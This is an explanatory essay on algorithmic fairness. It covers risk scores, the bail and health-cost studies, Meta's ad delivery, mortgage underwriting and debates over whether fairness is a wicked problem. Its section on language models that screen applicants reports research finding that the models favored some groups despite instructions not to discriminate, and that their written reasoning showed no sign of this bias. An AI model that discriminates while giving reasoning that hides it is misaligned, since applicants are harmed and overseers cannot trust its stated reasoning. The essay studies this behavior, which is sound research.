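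This kind of test is harder to run for race. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so researchers cannot change a defendant's race and rerun the program, but a model can still produce a large disparity from inputs such as an address or an arrest record. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for such cases that applies to both officials and algorithms. The measure compares people who are similarly qualified, or similarly risky, and counts any remaining difference between groups as unjustified, whether or not anyone considered race or meant to discriminate.

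Jung and colleagues avoid the common mistake of adjusting for every fact the decision-maker used. Suppose an employer rejects everyone with a gap in their work history, mothers have more gaps than other applicants, and gaps do not predict job performance. An analyst who compares only applicants with the same gaps will find no disparity, because the adjustment hides the effect of the rule that caused it. Jung and colleagues would find the disparity by comparing equally qualified applicants, though someone must still define "qualified".

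### The bail simulation

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three co-authors present the most ambitious evidence that an algorithm could improve on officials' decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They had records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the defendants who were released, using age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for missing a court date, which is easy to overlook in its headline results.

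To compare the model with judges, the researchers had to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They relied on the fact that courts assign judges to shifts in a way that gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. If lenient judges released 85 of every 100 people and strict judges released 75, for example, the researchers would start with the 85, whose later conduct was on record, and use the model to select the 10 riskiest to jail. They would then compare the remaining 75 with the 75 released by the strict judges. The model's selections were better. The judges also misjudged the riskiest defendants. They released about half of the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

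For their main results, the researchers simulated a rule for the whole city. At the judges' jailing rate, the model would have cut crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The researchers also reported reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and said the city could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities.

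The smaller disparities did not come from better prediction. They came from a constraint that the researchers added to the release rule.

| Release rule | Reduction in crime | Black share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | – | 57% |
| Model with no constraint | 24.7% | 60% |
| Model with equal jailing rates for each racial group | 23.0% | 49% |

Without a constraint on race, the model would have produced a jail population with a slightly larger share of Black people than the judges' decisions did. Requiring it to jail every group at the same rate would have made the reduction in crime less than two percentage points smaller. This illustrates what defenders mean when they say that algorithms make value choices explicit. A city council could compare the last two rows of the table and vote, but it could not get equivalent figures from a judge, whose decisions cannot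 be rerun with and without a constraint.

These are simulations because no judge released or jailed anyone on the model's advice. The citywide figures also assume that the people judges jailed would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The researchers checked how far the results depended on this assumption, which may not hold if judges saw something in the courtroom that was not in the file, such as a family there to offer support. The figures also assume that judges would follow the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

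Other economists have since shown that analysts can test for discrimination despite the missing outcomes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) also used the differences between lenient and strict judges in New York, but to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The paper's machine-learning model, which did not use race as an input, recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This result supports the claim that analysts can measure bias in an algorithm. It also gives reason to doubt that a more accurate model will be fair without further work.

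*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) rejects much of the research on fairness metrics but does not object to the bail study's comparison. It points out that the comparison does not settle how many people a city should jail to prevent a given amount of crime. The bail study makes the same point, and argues that the model would do better than judges whatever tradeoff society chooses.

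### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Mullainathan's other study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), is probably the best single case for his position. Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex illnesses for programs that give them extra attention, and the study examined one of these algorithms. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients whose scores reached the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th could qualify if their doctor agreed.

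The researchers compared the scores of almost 50,000 patients with their medical histories. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients rated very high-risk, black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify for that rating.

The bias came from the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm passed a calibration test much like the one that COMPAS passed. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less treatment. The algorithm therefore rated patients as healthier if they avoided the clinic or their doctors did not order tests. Better predictions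 of cost would not have helped, and an audit that used cost as the outcome would have found nothing wrong.

The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers got this figure from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients on the margin were equally healthy. Readers often mistake the figure for the effect of a new label.

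The researchers separately tested new labels by training models on the same data to predict different outcomes. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top group were black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, the share rose to 26.7%, still far below the 46.5% produced by the swap. The swap could use each patient's recorded illnesses and race, while the new model had to predict illness without knowing race.

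The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from more than 3.5 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess to 7,758. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* calls this an 84% reduction in bias. Few remedies for discrimination by people have come close to that, although the result is based on stored records and does not show how many patients got better care.

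The repair was easy partly because everyone involved agreed that the program should help the sickest patients. If a hospital had said that it ran the program to save money, the original label would have been reasonable, and the researchers themselves thought so up to a point. Choosing the label is part of problem formulation, the step that Rittel and Webber considered the wicked one. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the designers had taken this step without noticing and showed how it harmed black patients, but the step still requires judgment.

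### Fixes at Amazon, Durham and Meta

Narayanan looked for cases in which an organization fixed or mitigated a discriminatory algorithm and names three, adding that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

His oldest example is Amazon's résumé screener. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, Amazon engineers began building it in 2014 and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The screener marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers neutralized those terms but could not rule out that the models would sort applicants by sex in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team.

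Amazon withdrew the model, so the case is weak evidence that bias can be corrected. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, argues that withdrawing it was also a waste. The bias came from past hiring decisions, she writes, and "trashing the mirror does not heal the bruise". Amazon had learned something about its own hiring that would have taken months to discover by faxing out résumés, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, and Logg thinks its managers should have acted on it. A company can use a model to find bias in its past decisions without letting the model reject applicants.

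Police in Durham, England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to sort people in custody by their risk of reoffending, to help officers decide who could enter a rehabilitation program instead of facing prosecution. Most of its 34 inputs concerned criminal history, but two came from the person's postcode. After critics objected that the tool could penalize people for living in poor neighborhoods, the force kept using it but set about removing one of the postcode inputs. Such a correction is easy to understand, but its effect is harder to know because the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information.

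HART's developers made another choice that received less attention. They considered it worse to underestimate a dangerous person's risk than to overestimate a harmless person's, so they set the model to make more errors of the second kind. A cautious officer makes the same choice, but people can look up the ratio between the two kinds of error only for the model.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made the most elaborate of the three corrections. Advertisers pay to reach a target audience, and Meta's software decides which members of it see the ad. In 2019, researchers led by Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski found that Facebook showed ads for lumber jobs mostly to white men and ads for supermarket jobs mostly to women, even when both ads had the same target audience. The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in 2022. Under the settlement, Meta built its Variance Reduction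 System.

While a housing ad runs, Meta's system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of everyone eligible to see it. If the two groups differ too much, the system adjusts the ad's bids in the auctions for space on users' screens, then measures again. The settlement required Meta to reduce the difference by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered ads, and the difference by race to 10% or less for 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and locations because it does not ask users for their race.

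In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They found that it reduced the differences but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement had not ruled this out, because it counted how many times an ad appeared, not how many people saw it, and allowed Meta to close a gap by showing the ad less to the favored group. If 600 men and 400 women see a housing ad, Meta can equalize the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer men, which doesn't benefit any women.

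Imana and colleagues then designed a simpler method that reduced the differences, reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less. This gives some support to the view that bias can be corrected, because the flaw was in this particular correction and outsiders found both the flaw and a remedy. But Meta's numerical target measured the wrong thing even though the company faced a government lawsuit and had excellent engineers.

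### Searching for a less discriminatory model

All three organizations started with a complaint about a particular system. In a more systematic approach, developers look for a fairer model, or "less discriminatory alternative", before they deploy one. The term comes from American discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employment practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it to. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but may still lose if the plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the business as well.

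A developer can build hundreds of alternatives to a model in an afternoon, whereas it is hard to say what the alternative to a human recruiter's decisions would have been. Models with the same overall accuracy often make mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. The developer can therefore train many versions with different inputs, settings or random starting points, measure the accuracy and disparity of each, and pick the one with the least disparity among those that are accurate enough.

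Suppose an employer's first model predicts job performance correctly 81% of the time and selects 40% of men and 24% of women. Women's selection rate is 60% of men's, well below the 80% that US regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. Among 200 other versions, the employer finds one that is right 80.8% of the time and selects 38% of men and 31% of women, a ratio of 82%. If the first model was good enough for the business, the second probably is too.

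Searching for a model with less disparity is attractive because it avoids much of the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy. The impossibility results do not show that the first model a company trains has the smallest disparity possible. Emily Black and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), argue that the law should therefore require the companies that build and use the models to do the search, since applicants have no access to the models and cannot train alternatives.

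It is hard to define "accurate enough". The loss of accuracy in the example is 0.2 percentage points, but it could have been one point or three, and no theorem determines how much is acceptable. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan (a co-author of the impossibility proof) and Solon Barocas reached a similar conclusion in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). They found that a purely numerical definition does not work, partly because a model that looks better on past data may not be better on new applicants, and that the law has to rely on what is reasonable. The legal pressure to search for less discriminatory models has also weakened, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

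### Language models that screen applicants

Language models have made Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment almost free to repeat. An employer can give a model a résumé and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant. An auditor can ask the same question twice, changing only the name on the résumé.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran this test on commercial and openly available models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Earlier studies had suggested that telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that this stopped working when the task was more realistic, with a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models favored women over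 men and black applicants over white ones, whereas the employers in the fax study had favored applicants with white names. The models' bias appeared even when the only clue to an applicant's group was something like their college, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it.

Karvonen and Marks then corrected the openly available models by changing their internal representations of text. These representations are long lists of numbers, in which researchers can find a direction that tracks an attribute such as race. Karvonen and Marks used a simple set of artificial examples to find the directions for race and sex, and neutralized those directions while the model read a résumé. The gap usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, with little damage to the models' general performance.

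No one can correct a human recruiter this way, and the correction also worked in settings that the researchers had not used to build it. But outsiders can apply it only to models whose internal numbers they can access, which rules out most commercial products. The experiment also shows that an audit's result depends heavily on the test conditions. An employer who used only bare résumés to test the instruction not to discriminate would have sincerely but wrongly concluded that the problem was gone. The test also measures only whether the model treats two identical applicants alike, so a model that picked people at random would get a perfect score.

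### What the position concedes

People inside the field also worry about that last weakness. Raghavan led a study of 19 companies that sell automated hiring software, many of which advertise that their customers' workforces become more diverse. He told Fortune (2019) that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones. According to Narayanan, these vendors advertise their bias audits but have never let independent auditors check whether their products predict job performance.

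In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan treats fairness metrics as diagnostic tools that can detect bad cases of unfairness, but doubts that they can certify any system as fair. Even the diagnosis needs interpretation, since every realistic algorithm will fail at least one of the standard tests. He also repeats other scholars' warning that "a slightly fairer way of engaging in an unethical activity is still unethical".

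Mullainathan's concessions are about institutions. His 2018 paper argued that algorithms could reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", but a year later he wrote that the United States lacked it. He wanted companies to store the data used to build and test their algorithms, much as financial firms keep records of trades, and he wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Without those records, an algorithm's decisions can be as hard to examine as a recruiter's. The makers of the health algorithm cooperated with the researchers who found it biased, but Northpointe kept its own formula secret and disputed findings that it was biased.

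He also wrote that better algorithms would not resolve the deep, structural bias in American society. The new health label, for example, helps a program find black patients who are sicker than their bills suggest, but it does not address the reasons they received less care.

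## The view that algorithmic fairness is a wicked problem

Everyone involved in repairing the health algorithm agreed on its purpose, but there is no similar agreement about mortgages. In the United States, almost three-quarters of white households own their homes, but fewer than half of Black households do. Americans disagree about why this gap exists and what a lender's software should do about it.

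In *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness*, the Cornell information scientists Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke (2026) use mortgage lending to argue that algorithmic fairness is a wicked problem. People disagreed about whom to police, whom to hire and which children should get into which schools long before anyone wrote software for these decisions. Anyone who builds an algorithm for one of them has to choose an answer to the existing dispute, and people who rejected that answer when an official gave it will probably reject it again. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that "algorithmic fairness problems are not solvable" and that people can only work on them a little at a time.

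### A dispute older than the software

Gosciak and colleagues think that computer science is repeating the history of urban planning. After urban renewal, planners turned from expert models toward practical experience and public participation. After finding that their definitions of fairness conflict, computer scientists have begun to pay more attention to context and to the people their systems affect. The parallel is suggestive, but two fields can go through similar phases for different reasons, so the case depends on whether fairness problems have the properties that Rittel and Webber listed.

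Gosciak and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the claim. It mainly concerns decisions that allocate something, such as a loan or a school place, and not harms such as search results that repeat a stereotype. Planners often work for governments that already accept some duty to be fair, whereas a company may care mostly about accuracy, computing costs and growth. Gosciak and colleagues do not want anyone to give up equations, which they consider useful for trying out ideas.

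Other writers had already applied the term to technology. Ben Green used it to explain why technology alone cannot solve a city's social problems. In *The Smart Enough City* (2019), he criticizes technologists who replace complex problems with artificially simple ones. He criticizes Y Combinator, for example, a start-up investor that planned to build new cities and asked what a city should optimize for. Green thinks the question itself is mistaken, because a city's residents want conflicting things.

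He compares such plans to German forestry around 1800. Officials who feared a wood shortage cleared mixed forests and planted straight rows of uniform trees. Wood production soared, and other countries copied the method. After about a century, or one or two generations of trees, production fell sharply and some forests died, because the officials had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil rich and the trees resistant to disease. For decades they had measured timber accurately but had not tracked the soil and species the trees depended on.

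Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, explain why more data might not end a dispute about fairness. A designer who is uncertain about a standard can try to learn it, but sometimes there is no agreed standard to learn. They call this condition "normative indeterminacy" and connect it to wicked problems. They illustrate it with the old puzzle about how many grains of sand someone can remove from a heap before it stops being a heap.

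The same puzzle arises for a lender that rejects 10% of its white applicants. Most people would tolerate a rejection rate of 10.1% for similar Black applicants and object to one of 30%, but it is hard to say where the line falls. Some people think an exact line exists and researchers can find it by studying people's preferences. Others think no line is correct, and may refuse to let anyone build the system. A third group thinks the line is wherever a community agrees to put it. Dobbe and colleagues associate most research on fairness metrics with this third view. They object that engineers, lawyers and rejected applicants belong to different communities and use the word "fair" differently, so a metric that satisfies one community doesn't resolve its disagreement with the others.

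### Four accounts of the homeownership gap

When an American applies for a mortgage, the lender usually runs the application through underwriting software, which weighs facts such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts and down payment. The most widely used programs come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and that the federal government took over in 2008, so lenders nationwide follow their rules. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race and requires most of them to report their decisions.

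In 2021, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, used these reports to study more than two million applications from 2019. Lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The Markup partly blamed Classic FICO, the aging credit score that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required, which gives people credit for repaying loans but not for paying rent on time.

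Lenders' trade groups objected that the public reports leave out credit scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used confidential records that included the scores. They found that differences in applicants' recorded risk explained most of the gap in rejections, leaving only 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

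That is progress on a question of fact, because it suggests that most of the gap does not come from lenders treating identical files differently. But it could not settle the dispute, because anyone who thinks the credit score is itself unfair will reject an analysis that adjusts for it. Jung and colleagues' warning about adjusting for every fact a decision-maker used also applies here.

Gosciak and colleagues mention several explanations of the gap in homeownership. Each points to a different model.

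| Main cause of the gap | What a fair model would do |
|---|---|
| Lenders treat similar applicants differently | Give the same answer to any two applicants who differ only in race |
| Credit records omit evidence that people are reliable | Count rent payments and the money going in and out of a bank account |
| Past discrimination left Black families with less wealth | Make allowance for that history, for example with a different risk cut-off |
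| Lenders sold Black families loans on ruinous terms | Predict whether the borrower will be able to keep the home |

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black customers apply to a bank for loans, and the bank lends to everyone whose predicted risk of default is 5% or less. It approves 800 white applicants and 600 Black applicants. Race is not an input, so someone who worries only about unequal treatment sees nothing to fix.

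Someone who distrusts credit records finds, among the rejected applicants, 50 white and 150 Black people who have borrowed little but have paid their rent on time for years. Once the model counts rent, their predicted risk falls below 5%, and approvals rise to 850 white and 750 Black applicants. The remaining difference of 10 percentage points comes from smaller savings and down payments. Someone who attributes those to past discrimination wants the bank to accept a risk of up to 8% from Black applicants. The bank would then give different answers to two people who differ only in race, which the first account forbids and which may also be illegal. Someone who remembers the foreclosures of 2008 might also oppose the 8% cut-off because more Black borrowers would lose their homes.

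These people can agree on every number in the example and still disagree about what is fair, but some changes appeal to more than one side. Counting rent payments helps many Black applicants without using race, so both people who insist on equal treatment and people who distrust credit records can support it, just as people with different values could support old-age insurance in Lindblom's example.

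The rules on credit scores have moved slowly in this direction. Fannie Mae began to consider rent payments in its software in September 2021. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer credit scores in 2022, and in July 2025 its director announced that lenders could use one of them, VantageScore 4.0, instead of Classic FICO. The newer scores can count rent if someone reports it to the credit bureaus. Gosciak and colleagues complain that federal agencies resisted such simple changes until recently, and that better technical methods have little effect as long as lenders follow federal rules to keep their funding guarantees.

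### After the model passes the test

Suppose the bank's new model passes a calibration test, as COMPAS did, and the bank's engineers think they have finished. Gosciak and colleagues point out that a racial gap in homeownership would remain, and that the bank could do more, for instance by changing its cut-offs or helping with down payments.

The effect on the gap may be small. If the bank's city has 10,000 Black and 10,000 white households, and every additional approval creates one new homeowner, counting rent raises Black homeownership by 1.5 percentage points and white homeownership by 0.5. The gap then narrows from 29 points to 28.

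The bank could reply that its job is to treat applicants alike and that closing the gap is someone else's job. On that view there is a stopping rule, and the bank may well have met it. But the rule exists only because the bank has chosen one account of the problem. A regulator or a tenants' group with a different account can reopen the question, and the test result doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

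The new model's effect on homeownership is also hard to measure, because interest rates, house prices and wages all change in the meantime. The bank can, however, measure the effect on approvals exactly by running both models on the same applications.

The applicants change too. Suppose people learn that the bank now counts rent, and 1,400 Black customers apply the following year, many of them with weak records. The bank approves 800, which is 50 more than it would have approved the year before. But its rejection rate for Black applicants rises from 25% to 43%, and a journalist who compared the two rates would reasonably suspect that the bank had become less fair. Gosciak and colleagues add that later data may differ so much from the training data that the model stops working well, as happened to Google Flu Trends, which tried to estimate flu cases from web searches.

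Researchers could separate the model's effect from that of interest rates if the bank introduced the model at randomly chosen branches first. They would still have to wait many years to learn whether the new owners kept their homes and built up any wealth.

### Problem formulation

The bank made its most important choices before anyone calculated a rejection rate. It decided to predict default, to predict it only for applicants, and to use the prediction to approve or reject them. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), Emily Black and colleagues explain problem formulation with a similar case, in which a bank wants creditworthy customers and decides to measure creditworthiness by the probability that a customer will miss a payment.

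The word could mean other things. Consider three borrowers:

- Ana loses her job in the first year, misses one payment and catches up two months later.
- Ben never misses a payment, but he moves his loan to a rival after a year, so the bank earns almost no interest.
- Carl pays on time for six years and then loses the house, which the bank sells for more than he owes.

Only Ana would count as a bad customer if the model were trained to predict missed payments in the first two years, only Ben if it were trained to predict the bank's profit, and only Carl if it were trained to predict whether the borrower still owned a home ten years later.

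The label also determines what a fairness metric measures. With the first label, equal false positive rates mean that the bank wrongly flags the same share of Black and white applicants who would have paid on time for two years. With the third, they mean that it wrongly flags the same share of Black and white applicants who would have kept a home for ten years. A bank could pass one test and fail the other. Most of the value choices are therefore made during problem formulation. Some come later, such as whether to set the cut-off at 5% or 8%, but the person who makes them is already working with somebody else's definition of a good borrower.

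Samir Passi and Solon Barocas describe how a company arrived at such a definition in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The company collected information from people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold it to dealers as "leads". Its managers wanted to improve the leads. The data scientists first defined a good lead as someone whom a dealer would finance, so their task was to match people with dealers who were likely to lend to them. Later they defined a good lead as someone with a credit score above 500, and the task became to sort people into two classes. A person with a score of 480 and a willing dealer nearby would have been a good lead under the first definition but not the second.

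Passi and Barocas observed a company team whose goal and prediction task changed together as it looked for a problem that data could help solve. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* calls this process "a negotiated translation". If the team had settled its goal first, critics would have had a chance to object to it. The designers of the health algorithm made a consequential choice through a similar process when they used cost as the label.

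Choosing the inputs involves a similar dilemma, according to Dobbe and colleagues. If the bank leaves rent out of the model, a tenant's perfect payment record can't help his application. If the bank includes every transaction in an applicant's account, it may predict default better, but it also learns where he shops and which doctors he pays. Dobbe and colleagues quote Rittel and Webber's summary of the difficulty, "The formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" They also want developers to keep open the option of not building the system at all.

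Some formulations are still better than others. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends testing whether a label predicts related outcomes. If missed payments in the first two years had little connection with later foreclosures, they would be a poor measure of creditworthiness, and the bank should stop using them. But a test like this cannot determine whether the bank should care more about its profit or about Carl's house, even if the bank could measure both perfectly.

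Green applies the point to research on fairness metrics as a whole, arguing that it too rests on a narrow problem formulation because it studies each decision in isolation. Under that formulation, the way to make lending fairer is to improve the approval decision. But by the time an application reaches the bank, the applicant has already saved a down payment or failed to, and has found a house in a particular neighborhood.

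### Testing the fit

Gosciak and colleagues find all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties of wicked problems in mortgage lending. This is too generous, mainly because some entries in their list describe a lending algorithm, while others describe the racial gap in homeownership. They themselves trace part of the disagreement about fair algorithms to "the wickedness of the underlying problem", by which they mean the gap. Judging the algorithm and the gap separately gives a more mixed result.

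| Property | Lending model | Homeownership gap |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Fits | Fits |
| No stopping rule | Fits | Fits |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Partly | Fits |
| No final test | Partly | Fits |
| Every attempt counts | Partly | Fits |
| No complete list of solutions | Partly | Fits |
| Essentially unique | Poor fit | Partly |
| Symptom of another problem | Fits | Fits |
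| The choice of explanation determines the remedy | Fits | Fits |
| No right to be wrong | Fits | Fits |

The first row is the strongest, and the history of the field supports it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) reports that disagreement over how to conceive of and formalize fairness has hindered progress in technical research. The last row is true but is weak evidence of wickedness, since it also holds for many tame problems.

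The description "good or bad, not true or false" fits the final verdict on a model. An engineer may be content with a technical correction while a policymaker wants more families to own homes, and no measurement proves either of them mistaken. But the dispute also contains many claims that are true or false, such as the Federal Reserve economists' finding about the size of the unexplained gap. Describing the whole dispute as a clash of values makes those claims too easy to ignore.

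The property that every attempt at a wicked problem counts was meant for things like freeways. But a bank can run a new model on last year's applications before it affects anyone, then use it alongside the old one for a few months and withdraw it if the results are bad. The bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid their loans, but these tests will reveal a large disparity in approvals.

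Gosciak and colleagues emphasize that a biased decision can do lasting harm. A family that a bank refuses a mortgage may keep paying rent for years while its neighbors build wealth. That is a good reason for caution. However, Rittel and Webber argued that planners cannot learn by trial and error, and the bank can. Its errors harm the applicants, who may get only one chance at a particular house.

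Of the properties of a wicked problem, "essentially unique" fits algorithmic fairness worst. American mortgage lenders rely on the same few credit scores and much of the same software, and they report their decisions in the same federal format, so an analyst can compare thousands of them. Gosciak and colleagues reply that lenders differ in their data, their organization and the values of the people involved. They also observe that leaving race out of a model removes bias in some settings but not in others, particularly those where the historical data carry the same patterns anyway. But that is a general lesson, and researchers could learn it only by comparing cases.

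A developer can search hundreds of versions of a model for the one with the smallest disparity, but it is much harder to list every way of narrowing the gap in homeownership. Gosciak and colleagues mention one proposal to bring the idea of reparations into decisions about loan denials. A developer who searched only through different settings of the same model would never find it.

A classification with more than two categories handles this mixture better. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper about AI and environmental problems, divides problems into tame, value-contested, knowledge-deficient and fully wicked ones. Turning a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy is a tame problem. Choosing among the bank's models is probably value-contested, because the bank can forecast approvals fairly well but people disagree about which result they prefer. The homeownership gap looks fully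 wicked, since people also disagree about its causes and cannot predict what a remedy would do over thirty years.

For problems where people disagree about values, Pérez-Ortiz recommends studying the wider system and comparing the options that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. The bank could publish the approvals and expected defaults under each cut-off, much as the New York bail study did with crime and jailing rates. This would help even people who think the problem is wicked, because they would at least be arguing about the same options.

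### Whether a precise version is still wicked

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) argue that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the problems they review are not wicked, though they admit that it is tempting to call them wicked and move on. They reviewed research for AI2050, a program funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Its list of ten problems to solve by 2050 ranges from making AI more capable to deploying it responsibly.

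They recommend separating facts from values. People first agree on a loss function, a formula that puts different kinds of bad results on one scale. The remaining question is then largely factual and should have a near-optimal answer.

The bank can state its problem as finding the model with the smallest gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, using only lawful inputs and allowing expected losses to rise by no more than 1%. A developer could find a good answer in an afternoon, and others could check it.

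The obvious reply is Rittel and Webber's, that someone had to choose the 1% and decide that the gap in approvals mattered but the gap in homeownership did not. The public administration researcher Hatipoğlu applies the same argument to welfare in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*. One of his examples is a British algorithm that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the claims it rated high-risk were legitimate. Better data might lower that figure, but officials cannot learn from any dataset how many honest claimants they may put under suspicion to catch one dishonest one.

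Leech and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the problems on their list directly involving human values are better candidates for wickedness, because these problems have no stopping rule and nobody can test the solutions. They include ensuring that everyone can share in AI's benefits and deploying AI responsibly, which is where most questions about fairness belong. For example, Leech and colleagues write that a technology that helps informed voters control their government counts as progress only for people who prefer democracy.

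Both sides accept that the calculation is tame once people agree on a formula, and they disagree mainly about how often that will happen. The makers of the health algorithm and their critics did agree on who should get extra care, and people who explain the homeownership gap differently can all support counting rent. In cases like these, calling a fairness problem unsolvable is too strong, at least until someone reopens the question.

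In other cases, some of the people involved never accepted the question on which the precise version is based. A tenants' group that blames past discrimination for the gap will not consider the bank's model nearly right just because it is close to optimal under the 1% limit. Stating the limit still has some value, because the group can see it and argue for 3%. Whether that argument can change anything depends on who has the authority to set the limit, which the bank's developers cannot calculate.

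## The view that fairness is a matter for politics and institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spent about five years co-writing a textbook on algorithmic fairness and came to think that the field was making a category error. A category error is the mistake of attributing to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a color to the number seven. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* argues that people make this mistake when they look for fairness in an algorithm's statistics, because an algorithm is one part of a court, a benefits office or a company, and only the whole institution can treat someone fairly or unfairly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had already called this a category error.

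Even if ProPublica had found that COMPAS had the same false positive rate for black and white defendants, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit in the future. Some people think this is always wrong, and others object that defendants cannot understand or challenge their scores. Narayanan doesn't take a side on these objections, but he complains that the dispute over racial disparity crowded them out.

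### Why so many people agreed on fairness

Narayanan thinks fairness became the main concern about algorithms because it suited many groups. It gave computer scientists a mathematical problem they could work on without studying courts, and legal scholars new puzzles under established laws. Journalists could report a gap in error rates that readers immediately recognized as wrong. Civil rights groups found a central computer program easier to measure than thousands of officials, so they could use it to draw attention to old inequalities. Companies preferred a bias audit to demands that they change how they hire.

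Fairness also seemed to offer a way around politics, but Narayanan calls this a mirage. Americans have argued about redistribution for generations, while an engineer who corrects a biased model appears to be fixing a fault or obeying an existing law. Someone still has to decide how strong the correction should be, and people who oppose redistribution will object once they see its effects.

### Why the harms continue

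He doubts that the movement has achieved much. Amazon, Durham's police and Meta changed their systems, but he found few other harms that anyone had adequately remedied by treating them as discrimination. This is an impression rather than a systematic count, and his examples omit the health algorithm, which is probably the best one. He gives three reasons why the other harms continue.

In some cases the institution was already broken. Some employers make applicants for retail and call-center jobs record answers on video, or play a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. German journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, and found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to a recording made the same applicant score much higher. A tool like this could pass the kind of bias audit New York City requires, as long as bookshelves were equally common in every group.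 The vendors have not let outsiders check whether their tools predict job performance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the applicants who pass are any better than those who fail.

Narayanan suspects that employers don't much care whether hiring software predicts performance, because ordinary interviews don't predict it well either and the software is cheaper. On this account, the software covers up a bad hiring process, and the bias audit is "a bandage for a bandage". He adds that companies rarely use these tools to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. A fairness metric applied to one system at a time cannot detect that poorly paid workers face such tests and well-paid workers do not. He admits that it is hard to test many critics' assumption that small corrections delay deeper reform.

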